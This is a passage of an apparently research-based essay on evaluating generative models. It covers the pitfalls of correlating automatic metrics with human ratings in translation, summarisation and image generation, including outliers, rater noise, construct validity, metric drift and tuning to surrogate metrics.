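The interviews revealed problems with the task that the scores alone would not have shown. Nearly half of the participants had trouble judging whether a text was "honest", partly because they thought this depended on the author's intentions. Some couldn't tell "readability" from "fluency". Others didn't know whether to judge how faithfully a text reproduced its source or how well it answered the question.

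All four methods put GPT-4 first overall and Mistral-7B last, but they disagreed about the two models in between. With only five people per method, that disagreement could reflect the people as much as the method. At €12 an hour, a participant cost €5.29 for the ratings and €12.28 for the pairwise comparisons. Those figures leave out the researcher's time, which is the main obstacle to using interviews in a large study.

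Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, show what written comments can add when the same people also compare and rate outputs. Twenty-eight creative professionals judged AI-generated advertisements, brand images, videos, web pages and app designs at three stages of work, from first ideas to final refinement. They compared outputs in pairs, explained their preferences, and rated how well each output followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked.

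The comments help explain why the professionals' level of agreement changed. Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). For advertising images, W rose from 0.35 at the first stage to 0.55 at the last. Over the same stages, the share of comments mentioning typography rose from 3% to about 34%, which suggests people were increasingly judging faults anyone could check.

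For web pages, agreement fell from 0.48 to 0.33. The comments suggest that by the last stage all the pages worked, so people chose by taste. One app designer wrote of going by "personal opinion and taste" at the middle stage. Without the comments, a researcher might have blamed the drop on careless raters.

Comments can also show a developer what to fix. The video model Veo 3.1 won 61% of its comparisons at the first stage but did badly at the last. Evaluators complained that it added new elements when the prompt asked for a small change, which a low win rate wouldn't have revealed.

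Hopkins and colleagues read through thousands of comments and drew up a codebook, a list of themes. GPT-4o labeled the comments with these themes, and the researchers checked their main findings against the original comments. The 34% therefore depends on what the codebook counts as typography and on how well GPT-4o applied it. The study is also limited by its small number of evaluators, only about five for each kind of work. Contra, the network of freelance professionals that ran the study, has an interest in showing that professional taste matters.

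Stated reasons can be wrong too. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers seem to have formed a general impression of a reply and then found errors to match it. A designer who dislikes an image might likewise blame the typography. A developer can test that explanation by correcting only the typography and asking whether the designer prefers the corrected image.

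## What does a high correlation with ratings show?

A high correlation shows that a metric's scores and people's ratings rose and fell together on one particular set of outputs. It doesn't show that the metric can tell two good models apart, which is what most researchers need it to do. Including a single terrible model can be enough to make the correlation high, while noise in the ratings can lower a correlation that would otherwise be high. The same metric can get very different coefficients depending on which models researchers test, how many they include and who rates them.

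### Outliers

Suppose people rate four good models 4.0, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6, and a metric scores them 72, 70, 70 and 72. Pearson's coefficient is zero, so the metric doesn't help rank these models. If we add a fifth model that writes gibberish, rated 1.0 and scored 40, Pearson's coefficient jumps to 0.99, although this shows only that the metric scores gibberish lower than good output. Spearman's coefficient would be only 0.53. The translation competition WMT therefore made its results more sensitive to outliers when it switched from Spearman to Pearson in 2014.

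Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked for such cases in the 2019 contest. To find outliers, they gave each system the score

z = (rating − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

and dropped any system with a z beyond 2.5 in either direction. In the invented example, the median rating is 4.2 and the median distance from it is 0.2, so the gibberish model gets a z of −10.8. A test based on the mean and standard deviation would have missed it. The bad model drags down the mean and inflates the standard deviation so much that it ends up less than two standard deviations from the mean.

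| Languages | Metric | Correlation, all systems | Correlation, no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2 compares a translation with the source sentence instead of a reference. Its correlation of 0.92 with human ratings in English–German came entirely from two of the 22 systems. With all systems included, BLEU looked almost as good as ESIM, a neural network trained to compare a translation with a reference. Without the outliers, BLEU was clearly worse.

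Removing outliers can also hide a real fault in a metric. In Gujarati–English, most metrics scored one very bad system too high, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation to 0.97. Researchers should report the correlation with and without outliers or, better, show the scatter plot.

### Wrong decisions about pairs of systems

Researchers mostly use a metric to decide whether a new system beats an old one. Mathur and colleagues checked how often that decision would have been right for 1,362 pairs of systems from the 2019 contest. For each pair, they tested whether the differences in human scores and in metric scores were each statistically significant.

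In half of the system pairs with no significant difference in BLEU, people still judged one system significantly better. Where the BLEU difference was significant but under 3 points, people saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Even at 3 to 5 points, they judged about a quarter of the pairs to be of similar quality. Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 to 2 points, and Mathur and colleagues found that a gain of that size reflected a real improvement only about half the time.

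ESIM, YiSi-1 (which compares a translation with a reference by meaning) and chrF (which counts shared runs of characters) made fewer mistakes than BLEU. But for each of the five metrics compared, more than half of its mistakes were common to all five, so a gain on several metrics at once is weaker evidence than it looks.

Some of BLEU's apparent false alarms may have been correct, because a larger sample of human ratings might have confirmed some of the small differences. The human scores were based on about 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system in the better-covered languages. The analysis also treats the contest's human scores as ground truth.

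### System averages and individual answers

ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest series of words it shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Chaganty and colleagues found that ROUGE-L correlated well with people's judgments of correctness when they averaged the scores for each of several question-answering systems. On the individual answers of one system, the correlation was only 0.31.

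Their counts for 1,455 different answers from all the systems help explain the gap:

| ROUGE-L score | Correct, according to people | Incorrect, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 285 | 19 |
| Below 0.5 | 815 | 336 |

A high score is good evidence that an answer is correct, since 94% of the high-scoring answers were. A low score is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because 71% of the low-scoring answers were also correct. One system correctly defined onomatopoeia as naming a thing "by a vocal imitation of the sound associated with it", but its answer scored 0.23 because the reference used other words.

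A developer who discarded every answer scoring below 0.5 would lose three quarters of the correct ones. Average scores can still rank systems sensibly if all the systems rephrase the reference about equally often. But a new system that answers more questions correctly than an old one could get a lower average if it rephrases the reference more often.

### Outputs of similar quality

Correlation also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. Suppose a metric's score is an output's true quality plus a random error, and the typical error is half as large as the typical difference in quality. The correlation between the metric and true quality is then 0.89. If researchers test the same metric on models whose quality varies a quarter as much, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the metric's errors are the same size.

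This became a practical problem in summarisation as models improved. The standard human ratings came from contests in 2008 and 2009, and by 2019 new models usually wrote better summaries than the best entrants. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) examined five metrics that all had a Kendall correlation of about 0.4 with the old ratings, so those ratings gave little reason to prefer any one of them. A search program then generated about 160,000 summaries, from random ones to the highest-scoring ones it could find for each metric.

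The five metrics mostly agreed with each other on the contest summaries, with Kendall correlations from 0.46 to 0.89. On generated summaries that beat a standard baseline, the correlations ran from −0.27 to 0.28, so at least some of the metrics must be wrong about good summaries. Nobody had rated those summaries, so Peyrard couldn't tell which metrics to trust.

The way Peyrard chose the good summaries probably exaggerates the drop. A summary qualified if it beat the baseline on at least one metric, so a summary that scored poorly on one metric had to score well on another, which pushes the correlations down.

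*Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with quality bands of equal width. The correlation between two embedding metrics, BERTScore and MoverScore, was 0.66 over the full range, but 0.30, 0.40 and 0.33 within the bottom, middle and top thirds. The metrics therefore disagreed about summaries of similar quality, whether good or bad. Peyrard had argued that width couldn't be the explanation, because the good summaries covered 38% of the scoring range and the contest summaries only 35%. The equal bands are a cleaner test, since they vary quality while holding width fixed. The dispute hardly matters to someone comparing two similar models, though, because a correlation over the full range overstates the metric's usefulness whichever explanation is right.

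The organisers of the 2019 translation contest had seen a similar drop. In seven of 18 language pairs, the metrics' correlation with human scores fell as they narrowed the comparison to the best systems, and it was close to zero or negative for the top four. Mathur and colleagues doubted that metrics were worse at judging strong systems. They computed the correlation for every group of four consecutive systems in the ranking and found that it varied widely throughout, not only at the top. In German–English, BLEU's correlation was about 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and about −1 for the top four. These groups share three systems, so those three must be nearly tied, and the fourth system in each group determines the result. Mathur and colleagues concluded that there were too few systems to say whether metrics fail on good translations.

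*References Matter* (2025) offers newer evidence from language models. Three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents written by four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. On individual summaries, common metrics correlated weakly or not at all with the students' ratings. The correlations were generally lower than for 16 models from 2017 to 2019, which other people had rated in an earlier study. The four newer models were all good and similar in quality, with average coherence ratings between 4.42 and 4.75 out of 5, so the metrics had little variation to detect.

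The metrics also scored each summary by its similarity to summaries that people had written. This is a doubtful standard when the models often do better than people, as they did here on most of the qualities rated. Extra reference summaries improved the correlations for the older models but not for the newer ones. The two datasets also had different documents and raters, so the fall in correlation may not be entirely due to better models.

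### Too few systems

A system-level correlation treats each system as one data point, and many studies have only a handful. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty converts r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3) for n systems. For r = 0.90, z is 1.47. With ten systems the standard error is 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.73 to 2.21. Converted back, this gives a correlation between 0.62 and 0.98.

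| Number of systems | 95% interval around an observed 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.82 to 0.95 |

These intervals assume that the scores roughly follow a bell curve and that the systems are a random sample. Real systems are often variants of one another, which makes the true uncertainty larger. Rating more outputs makes each system's average more precise but doesn't increase the number of systems.

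*REAL* (2026), which introduces an automatic judge of how lifelike synthetic speech sounds, reports a correlation of 0.96 between the judge's win rates and people's. The correlation is based on four speech systems, so by the same formula its confidence interval runs from about zero to nearly 1. The judge put all four in the right order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But it underestimated one system's win rate by 14.6 percentage points and overestimated another's by 13.4. Errors like these, which pull all the scores towards the middle, don't lower Pearson's coefficient much because the points still lie close to a straight line.

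Wide intervals are common in summarisation too. *The illusion of a perfect metric* cites a 2021 study by Deutsch and colleagues, who estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

### Noisy raters

The problems so far mostly make metrics look better than they are, or make the result unstable. Random error in the ratings makes them look worse. If the error has nothing to do with the metric, it adds to the spread of the ratings without bringing them any closer to the metric's scores. The correlation therefore shrinks:

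observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings)

Half of the variance in Chaganty and colleagues' ratings of summaries came from differences between annotators, so a single rating had a reliability of 0.5. A metric with a true correlation of 0.90 would appear to have one of 0.90 × √0.5, or about 0.64. Averaging several raters recovers much of the loss:

| Raters per output | Reliability | Metric with a true correlation of 0.90 | Perfect metric |
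|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

So two papers could report correlations of 0.64 and 0.86 for equally good metrics. The noise also helps explain why correlations are usually higher for systems than for individual outputs, since averaging hundreds of ratings per system reduces it.

Researchers can reverse the formula by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability, but only if they know the reliability well. An observed correlation of 0.55 becomes 0.78 if the reliability is 0.5, but only 0.66 if it is 0.7. With a reliability of 0.5, an observed 0.80 would become 1.13, which is impossible for a correlation. The reliability estimate might then be too low, or the metric might share the raters' biases, so that the raters' errors aren't independent of the metric's scores.

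### Pairwise accuracy

Translation researchers have largely replaced Pearson's coefficient with pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of models that the metric puts in the same order as people do. WMT dropped Pearson from its ranking of metrics in 2024. Pairwise accuracy is closer to how people use a metric, and outliers distort it less. In the example with the gibberish model, the metric gets 50% of the pairs right among the four good models, counting a tie as half right. Adding the gibberish model raises this to 70%, while Pearson's coefficient rises from zero to 0.99.

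Easy pairs still inflate pairwise accuracy. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), language models scored how successful conversations were. The two best models picked the more successful conversation in 93.6% and 90.3% of clear-cut pairs, but no model reached 70% on general pairs. Choosing the longer conversation was right for 83.2% of the clear-cut pairs and 61.3% of the general ones. A pairwise accuracy therefore means little unless readers know how far apart the two items in each pair were and how well a trivial rule would do.

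Ordinary pairwise accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. A metric that reverses two systems people can barely separate loses as much as one that reverses an obvious winner and loser. Soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects this. For each pair, a significance test gives a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the human scores favour one system, and a second test does the same for the metric's scores. The metric's credit is 1 minus the absolute difference between these numbers. If the human number is 0.55 and the metric's is 0.45, the metric gets 0.90, even though it ranks the other system higher. If the human number is 0.99 and the metric's is still 0.45, it gets 0.46.

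Ties cause another difficulty when metrics score individual translations. People often give two translations the same score, for example because neither contains an error, but many metrics produce long decimals that almost never tie. Tie-calibrated pairwise accuracy, which Deutsch and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats any metric difference below a threshold as a tie and gives credit when people also scored the two translations equally. To compare metrics fairly, researchers set each metric's threshold to the value that gives it the best result.

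### Metrics that outrank people

By these measures, some metrics now do better than human evaluators. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) used seven sets of translations that several groups of people had scored. It treated one group's MQM scores as ground truth and ranked the other groups alongside the automatic metrics. No rater belonged to more than one group, because raters' agreement with their own scores would have inflated the human groups' results. The table shows results for English–German from 2020 to 2023 and English–Spanish in 2024.

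| Test | Systems: best human group | Systems: leading metric | Translations: best human group | Translations: leading metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 96.5% | 86.8% | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| 2022 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 61.1% | 59.3% |
| 2023 | 93.5% | 94.5% | 58.4% | 62.5% |
| 2024 | 80.1% | 86.1% | 63.8% | 69.2% |

The figures for systems are soft pairwise accuracies, and those for individual translations are tie-calibrated. Some of the gaps between people and metrics are not statistically significant. The 2024 test compared the metrics with only one human group, which used a simpler method than MQM.

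Agreement with human raters can't show that a metric is more accurate than they are. If raters mislabel 10 of 100 outputs and researchers treat their labels as the truth, a metric that is right about all 100 outputs will agree with the raters on only 90. It will score lower than a metric that makes the same 10 mistakes as the raters and so agrees with them on all 100.

If raters' mistakes are random, researchers can show that a metric is better than a single rater. Two raters with a reliability of 0.5 correlate at only 0.5 with each other, while the metric in the earlier example correlates at 0.64 with either of them. But the same data can't show that the metric is better than the whole panel, because the panel's average defines the right answer. Researchers would need more accurate ratings to show that, such as those Freitag and colleagues collected from professional translators when they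 re-scored the 2020 contest.

Proietti and colleagues think it is too early to claim that metrics have matched people, for several reasons. Tie calibration favours metrics with continuous scores over people, who use a limited set of values. Some of the human scores may be poor. The 2023 English–German test had only 145 usable segments, and most of the human groups were not statistically significantly better than BLEU at ranking systems on it.

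The translations may also have been too easy to judge. One of the "metrics" measured only fluency, yet it ranked systems about as well as one of the human groups and did better than that group on individual translations. If fluency alone can match people's rankings, the test contains few of the mistranslations that separate a good judge from a bad one. Proietti and colleagues recommend harder texts, material unlike the metrics' training data, and several careful ratings per translation.

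They also doubt that a metric's rise in the rankings still means progress. The metric may gain a few points by judging translations better or by imitating the particular people who supplied the scores. In 2024, Finkelstein and colleagues deliberately tuned a metric to match the raters and reached exceptionally high agreement with them.

### The 2025 and 2026 contests

The best metric also depends on whether researchers compare it with human ratings of whole systems or of individual segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking systems, while older metrics that use reference translations were better on segments. Someone choosing a translation system might therefore use a language model, while someone looking for bad passages in a document might do better with an older metric, if they have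 a reference. The paper also reports that robustness across many languages remained a major problem.

For the 2026 contest, the organisers changed how people scored the translations. According to the WMT (2026) rules, annotators saw three systems' translations at once, marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. Seeing several translations together may help annotators score them consistently, but it may also make a mediocre translation look good beside two bad ones.

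One task for entrants was to identify translations without errors, which requires a cut-off score. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, report that their only data for setting one came from the old method. They therefore chose a prompt for their language-model judge whose accuracy changed little when the cut-off moved, even if another prompt had slightly higher peak accuracy.

*Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the contest's findings, subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". The subtitle suggests that small models anyone can download did well against much larger ones. It doesn't show how much metrics improved in a year, because a metric that did better in 2026 than in 2025 may simply suit the new human scores better.

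## Can a metric agree with raters and still measure the wrong thing?

It can, if the raters' scores depend mostly on something other than what the researcher asked about. Suppose researchers ask how faithfully images match their prompts, but raters give attractive images high marks almost regardless of what they show:

rating = 0.8 × beauty + 0.2 × faithfulness

Suppose also that beauty and faithfulness are uncorrelated and that each has a variance of 1 across the images. The ratings then have a variance of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, or a standard deviation of about 0.825. A metric that measures beauty perfectly has a correlation of 0.8 / 0.825 ≈ 0.97 with the ratings, and one that measures faithfulness perfectly has a correlation of 0.2 / 0.825 ≈ 0.24.

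| What the metric measures | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|
| Beauty only | 0.97 |
| Beauty and faithfulness equally | 0.86 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.24 |

A researcher who picked the metric with the highest correlation would choose the one that ignores the prompt. The ratings have poor construct validity because they mostly measure beauty when they are supposed to measure faithfulness.

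A metric can correlate strongly with even perfect ratings and still measure the wrong quality. Stronger image models tend to produce prettier pictures and also follow prompts better. If these two qualities have a correlation of 0.9 across models, a metric that measures only beauty will have a correlation of 0.9 with perfect ratings of prompt-following. To tell which quality the metric measures, researchers need images that have one without the other, such as a beautiful picture of an astronaut riding a horse when the prompt asked for a horse riding an astronaut. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey of image generation by Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, concludes that evaluation metrics do favor plausible-looking images over ones that meet the prompt's requirements.

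### Checking what a metric responds to

*What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024) examined CLIPScore, TIFA, VPEval and DSG, four faithfulness metrics that all correlate with human ratings. The last three check the prompt piece by piece. VPEval turns the prompt into small programs instead of plain questions, and DSG accounts for how the questions depend on each other, so if there is no dog, "Is the dog purple?" automatically counts as wrong.

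The researchers set a few basic requirements for a metric, such as responding to both the text and the image and not relying on known shortcuts. None of the four metrics met them all. For example, the question-answering metrics probably benefit from vision models' tendency to answer "yes". The right answer to "Is there a dog?" is yes whenever the prompt asks for a dog, so a model that answers "yes" too readily will pass images with no dog.

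Ross and colleagues also conclude that the metrics depend too little on the image, but their evidence for this is weaker. They found almost no correlation between the scores and what they call visual properties, such as how easily people can picture the words in the prompt. These are properties of the words, however, so a metric's scores could depend heavily on the image without correlating with them. A more direct test keeps the prompt fixed and changes the image in a known way.

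### Images with known errors

Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) built such a test, T2IScoreScore, in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* They object that inventors of a metric usually validate it on rated images they assembled themselves, as TIFA's team did. The inventors may unintentionally choose examples that suit their metric, and the ratings may include judgments of quality and style unrelated to the prompt.

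T2IScoreScore has 165 prompts and about 2,800 images, with 4 to 76 images per prompt. The images for each prompt form a graph that starts with error-free images and adds a specific error at each step. If the prompt asks for a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, one step leads to pictures without fruit and another to pictures with a blue shirt. Both then lead to pictures with a blue shirt and no fruit. A picture with both errors is worse than a picture with only one, but the test doesn't compare the missing fruit with the blue shirt, because people could reasonably disagree about which is worse.

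Saxon and colleagues made the graphs in three ways. For some, they planned the errors and generated images to match. For others, they arranged stock photographs by their differences and wrote a prompt that fitted one of them. For the rest, they generated many images from one prompt and labelled the mistakes the image models had made. Three people checked every graph.

The ordering test follows each path through a graph and computes Spearman's correlation between the number of errors and the metric's scores, with 100% for a perfect order. The separation test measures how well the scores divide two neighbouring groups of images. For every possible cut-off, it calculates the difference between the shares of the two groups that score below it, then takes the largest difference. Suppose four correct images score 70, 75, 80 and 85, and four images with an error score 50, 60, 65 and 72. A cut-off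 of 68 has three of the four flawed images below it and none of the correct ones, a difference of 75%. No other cut-off gives a larger difference, so the separation is 75%.

The table shows results for some of the 19 metric versions they tested. ALIGNScore works like CLIPScore but uses a different model. VIEScore is a numerical score taken directly from a vision model.

| Metric | Ordering, all graphs | Ordering, real model errors | Separation, all graphs | Separation, real model errors |
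|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4% | 69.3% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| ALIGNScore | 73.9% | 62.6% | 92.8% | 87.9% |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9% | 69.5% | 83.2% | 73.7% |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 79.6% | 73.0% | 84.2% | 76.6% |
| VIEScore | 37.8% | 33.2% | 51.8% | 50.7% |

On real model errors, only four of the 17 more compute-intensive versions ordered the images better than CLIPScore, and none came within nine percentage points of it on separation. The researchers roughly estimate that the versions with GPT-4V need about a million times as much computation as CLIPScore. Yet the papers introducing TIFA, DSG and VIEScore had each reported that the new metric agreed with people better than CLIPScore did.

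Both results can be true because TIFA's validation pooled images from 160 prompts, while T2IScoreScore only compares images made for the same prompt. If CLIPScore gives some prompts higher scores than others regardless of what the image shows, its pooled correlation will be lower, but it can still pick the better of two images for one prompt.

CLIPScore's lead on separation is less impressive than it looks. CLIPScore produces decimals that almost never tie, while TIFA and DSG can give only a few different scores per prompt. The groups are also small, with an average of 3.4 images that share a prompt and an error count. With three images in each group, a metric that produced random decimals would average 57% on separation. Separation ignores direction too, so a metric that always scored the flawed images higher would get 100%.

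The ordering test has a smaller bias the other way. If four images have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, a metric that scores them 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gets 100%, but one that scores them 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 gets only 95%. Given both biases, the safest conclusion is that the metrics that take more compute ordered images slightly better at best, a much smaller advantage than their inventors' validations suggested.

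The test has other limits. It counts all errors equally, so a metric that misses serious errors can score as well as one that misses trivial ones. People still had to label and check the errors. Its generated images came from older models such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, whose mistakes may differ from those of current models. Saxon and colleagues didn't test how well people would do, but they suspect that people giving simple ratings without instructions might not do much better than the metrics.

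### Later tests

CLIPScore's performance matters in practice because many influential image and video projects have relied on it, as *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025) points out. Later work was less favourable to CLIPScore.

In *CROC*, Leiter, Asano and colleagues (2025) generated images from pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as "a white sheep" and "a blue sheep". For the first prompt, a metric should score the white sheep higher than the blue one. They ran six metrics on more than a million prompt-image pairs that nobody had checked by hand. VQAScore, which is the probability a vision model gives to "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt, was best in six of the twelve comparisons. ALIGNScore and BLIP2-ITM, two of the metrics that need less compute, were best in another five. CLIPScore came last in all twelve, partly because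 it cuts off long prompts and many of these were long.

The differences were larger on a second set, which covered things that are hard for image models to draw, such as exact numbers of objects and particular fingers. One person went through 56,000 images in about 25 hours and removed more than half because they didn't match the prompt. In choosing between two images, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, CLIPScore and the other older metrics averaged at most 70% correct, compared with at least 85% for VQAScore and the team's own metric, CROCScore. But even the best of the freely available metrics failed on 24% of the cases about body parts, and many metrics mishandled prompts with a negation, such as "a person and no car".

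Saxon and colleagues hadn't tested VQAScore, so the two studies don't contradict each other. CLIPScore may have matched its rivals in 2024 because the vision models they relied on were still weak. Saxon and colleagues' complaint also applies to CROCScore, since its inventors built the test on which it did so well. However, CROCScore also beat the other freely available metrics on most measures in three outside tests.

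### Realism, variety and copying

Raters can answer a question accurately and still leave out something essential about a model. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reports what was then the largest experiment on how realistic generated images look. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses about images from 41 models. Each time, they saw either a generated image or one from the model's training data and said whether it was real. The more often participants misjudged a model's images, the more realistic the model was considered.

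Stein and colleagues compared these results with 17 automatic metrics. The best known is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which converts 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images into lists of numbers using an image classifier called Inception-V3. It then measures how far apart the two collections are. If each image had only one number, the distance would be

(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

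So FID penalises a model whose typical image is wrong and also one whose images vary too little.

No metric computed with Inception-V3 correlated strongly with people's judgments, except on CIFAR10, a dataset of tiny, simple images. People found diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, the most realistic on three of the four datasets, but FID often ranked them below GANs, an older type of model. Part of the reason is that Inception-V3 was trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object and often relies on the wrong parts of an image. On portraits, for example, it relied mostly on areas outside the face. When Stein and colleagues replaced it with a newer network, DINOv2, FID's distance formula matched people's judgments much better.

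The disagreement between FID and human ratings could have been justified if the realistic models had produced less varied images. Stein and colleagues measured variety separately and found that it didn't explain the disagreement. They also checked that people weren't mistaking unusual real photographs for fakes.

They had to measure variety separately because ratings of single images can't show it. If a model produces output x with probability G(x), and raters give that output a score of s(x), the model's average score is

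Σ G(x) × s(x)

When raters score outputs one at a time, a model's average can't exceed the score of the best single output. Franca and Tong point out that a model can therefore get the highest possible average by producing that one output every time. This holds for ratings of beauty or faithfulness, and for comparisons with a fixed set of opponents. Better raters wouldn't solve the problem, because a single image doesn't show what else the model produces. In Stein and colleagues' study, people mistook images from the model DiT for real ones more often at a setting that also made its images of each kind of object more alike.

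Realism scores also fail to detect copying. A program that returned photographs from its training data would score very well, because its images would be real. Stein and colleagues found exact copies of CIFAR10 training images in the output of most models trained on that dataset, but not in the output of models trained on the larger datasets.

Two automatic metrics for detecting copying also failed. Both compare a model's images with its training set. To test them, the researchers replaced the training set with images the model had never seen and so couldn't have copied. The metrics gave almost the same results as before, which means they were mainly measuring something other than copying. The researchers recommend searching for copied images directly, even though it is slow.

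### When models change

A metric can also be valid for one generation of models but not the next. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined GenEval, a popular test that uses an object detector to check whether an image shows, say, three dogs or a red car. When GenEval came out, it agreed with people on 83% of images. The researchers collected more than 23,000 new judgments on eight models released between 2022 and 2025. The table shows the percentage of images that matched their prompts.

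| Model | According to GenEval | According to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.98. Yet GenEval underestimates Gemini by 17.7 points and ranks it below Bagel, but people rated Gemini 5.4 points higher than Bagel. The correlation is high because the two oldest models score far below the rest in both columns.

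GenEval's detector was trained on ordinary photographs, in which people or chairs usually surround a dining table. When Bagel generated a dining table without people or chairs, the detector missed it. The scores became wrong because newer models produced images unlike those on which the detector had worked well, whether or not developers exploited this weakness.

Kamath and colleagues propose a replacement metric, Soft-TIFA, which checks each object, attribute and relation in the prompt separately. Its scores were close to people's judgments on the models they tested, and they expect it to stay reliable for longer than a metric based on one question about the whole prompt. They warn that their new test could become outdated too.

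### Tuning models to a metric

The risk grows when developers use a metric to decide how to change a model. Suppose again that a metric measures only beauty and has a correlation of 0.9 with faithfulness across existing models. If a developer trains a model to score higher on this metric, its images will get prettier but may not get more faithful. Beauty and faithfulness were correlated because earlier developers had improved both, not because beauty causes faithfulness.

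The correlation can even be perfect among the old models and again among the new ones while the metric gives the wrong answer about the change between them:

| | Metric scores | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Three models before tuning | 60, 70, 80 | 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 |
| The same models after tuning | 80, 90, 100 | 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 |

Within each row, the metric's scores have a correlation of 1 with quality. But tuning raised the average score by 20 points and lowered average quality by half a point.

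Medical researchers face the same problem. Trials that wait for deaths or other serious outcomes are long and expensive, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), explain that the treatment's effect on the surrogate must reliably predict its effect on the outcome, and that a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is not enough. DeMets adds in later slides, *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, that the surrogate must capture all of the treatment's effects on the outcome, so blood pressure is not a valid surrogate for a drug that lowers it but harms the patient in some other way.

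The newsletter Healthy Skepticism describes the drugs encainide and flecainide, which doctors used partly because they reduced irregular heartbeats on patients' electrocardiograms. In a randomised trial, patients who took them were more than twice as likely to die as those who took a placebo. Tuning a generative model is like giving the drug, and the metric is a surrogate, as the irregular heartbeats were. A correlation between the metric and ratings across existing models is therefore the kind of evidence that Fleming and DeMets consider insufficient.

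ROUGE, which measures a summary's word overlap with human-written summaries, may be an example. *Mind the Gap* (Conroy and Dang, 2008) studied three years of a contest in which programs summarised 25 to 50 news articles in up to 250 words. The best version of ROUGE for each year had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with people's ratings of the programs' content. Over the three years, the programs' ROUGE scores rose until the best matched those of human writers, but people still rated every program's content significantly below that of the human summaries.

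One cause was that many programs reached the word limit and stopped mid-sentence. In 2007, the 17 programs that did this averaged a content rating of 2.46 out of 5, compared with 2.79 for the 15 that finished their sentences. The two groups' ROUGE scores did not differ significantly. ROUGE gave developers no incentive to fix the problem, and a partial sentence added words that could match the human summaries.

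The raters had all written summaries for the contest, and they rated their own 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than other people's. That difference is far too small to explain the gap, since in 2007 even the summaries they hadn't written averaged 4.65. Conroy and Dang don't say how far teams had tuned their programs to ROUGE, so the study doesn't prove that tuning caused the gap. But it shows that a metric can correlate strongly with ratings across programs and still give the wrong answer about whether the best programs write summaries as well as people do.

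*Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (Deutsch and Roth, 2020) examines which words ROUGE and BERTScore match between two summaries. It argues that the scores mostly reflect whether the summaries discuss the same topics, rather than whether they contain the same information. Two summaries about the same election could match well even if they named different winners.

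### The best score for repeating one sentence

A model can get the best possible score on some metrics by producing useless output. Franca and Tong prove this for generative perplexity, the standard metric for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it one word at a time. An older language model, usually GPT-2, estimates how likely each word of the generated text is. Lower scores are better, and a perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the words were as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options.

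Suppose the scoring model correctly assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 to the only four possible sentences. Their surprise is then 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. A generator that produces the sentences with those probabilities has an average surprise of 1.75 bits and a perplexity of 2^1.75, or about 3.4, per sentence. A generator that always repeats the first sentence has an average surprise of 1 bit and a perplexity of 2, which counts as a better score because lower perplexity is better.

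In general, the average surprise is the sum of two quantities:

variety of the generated texts + their divergence from the scoring model

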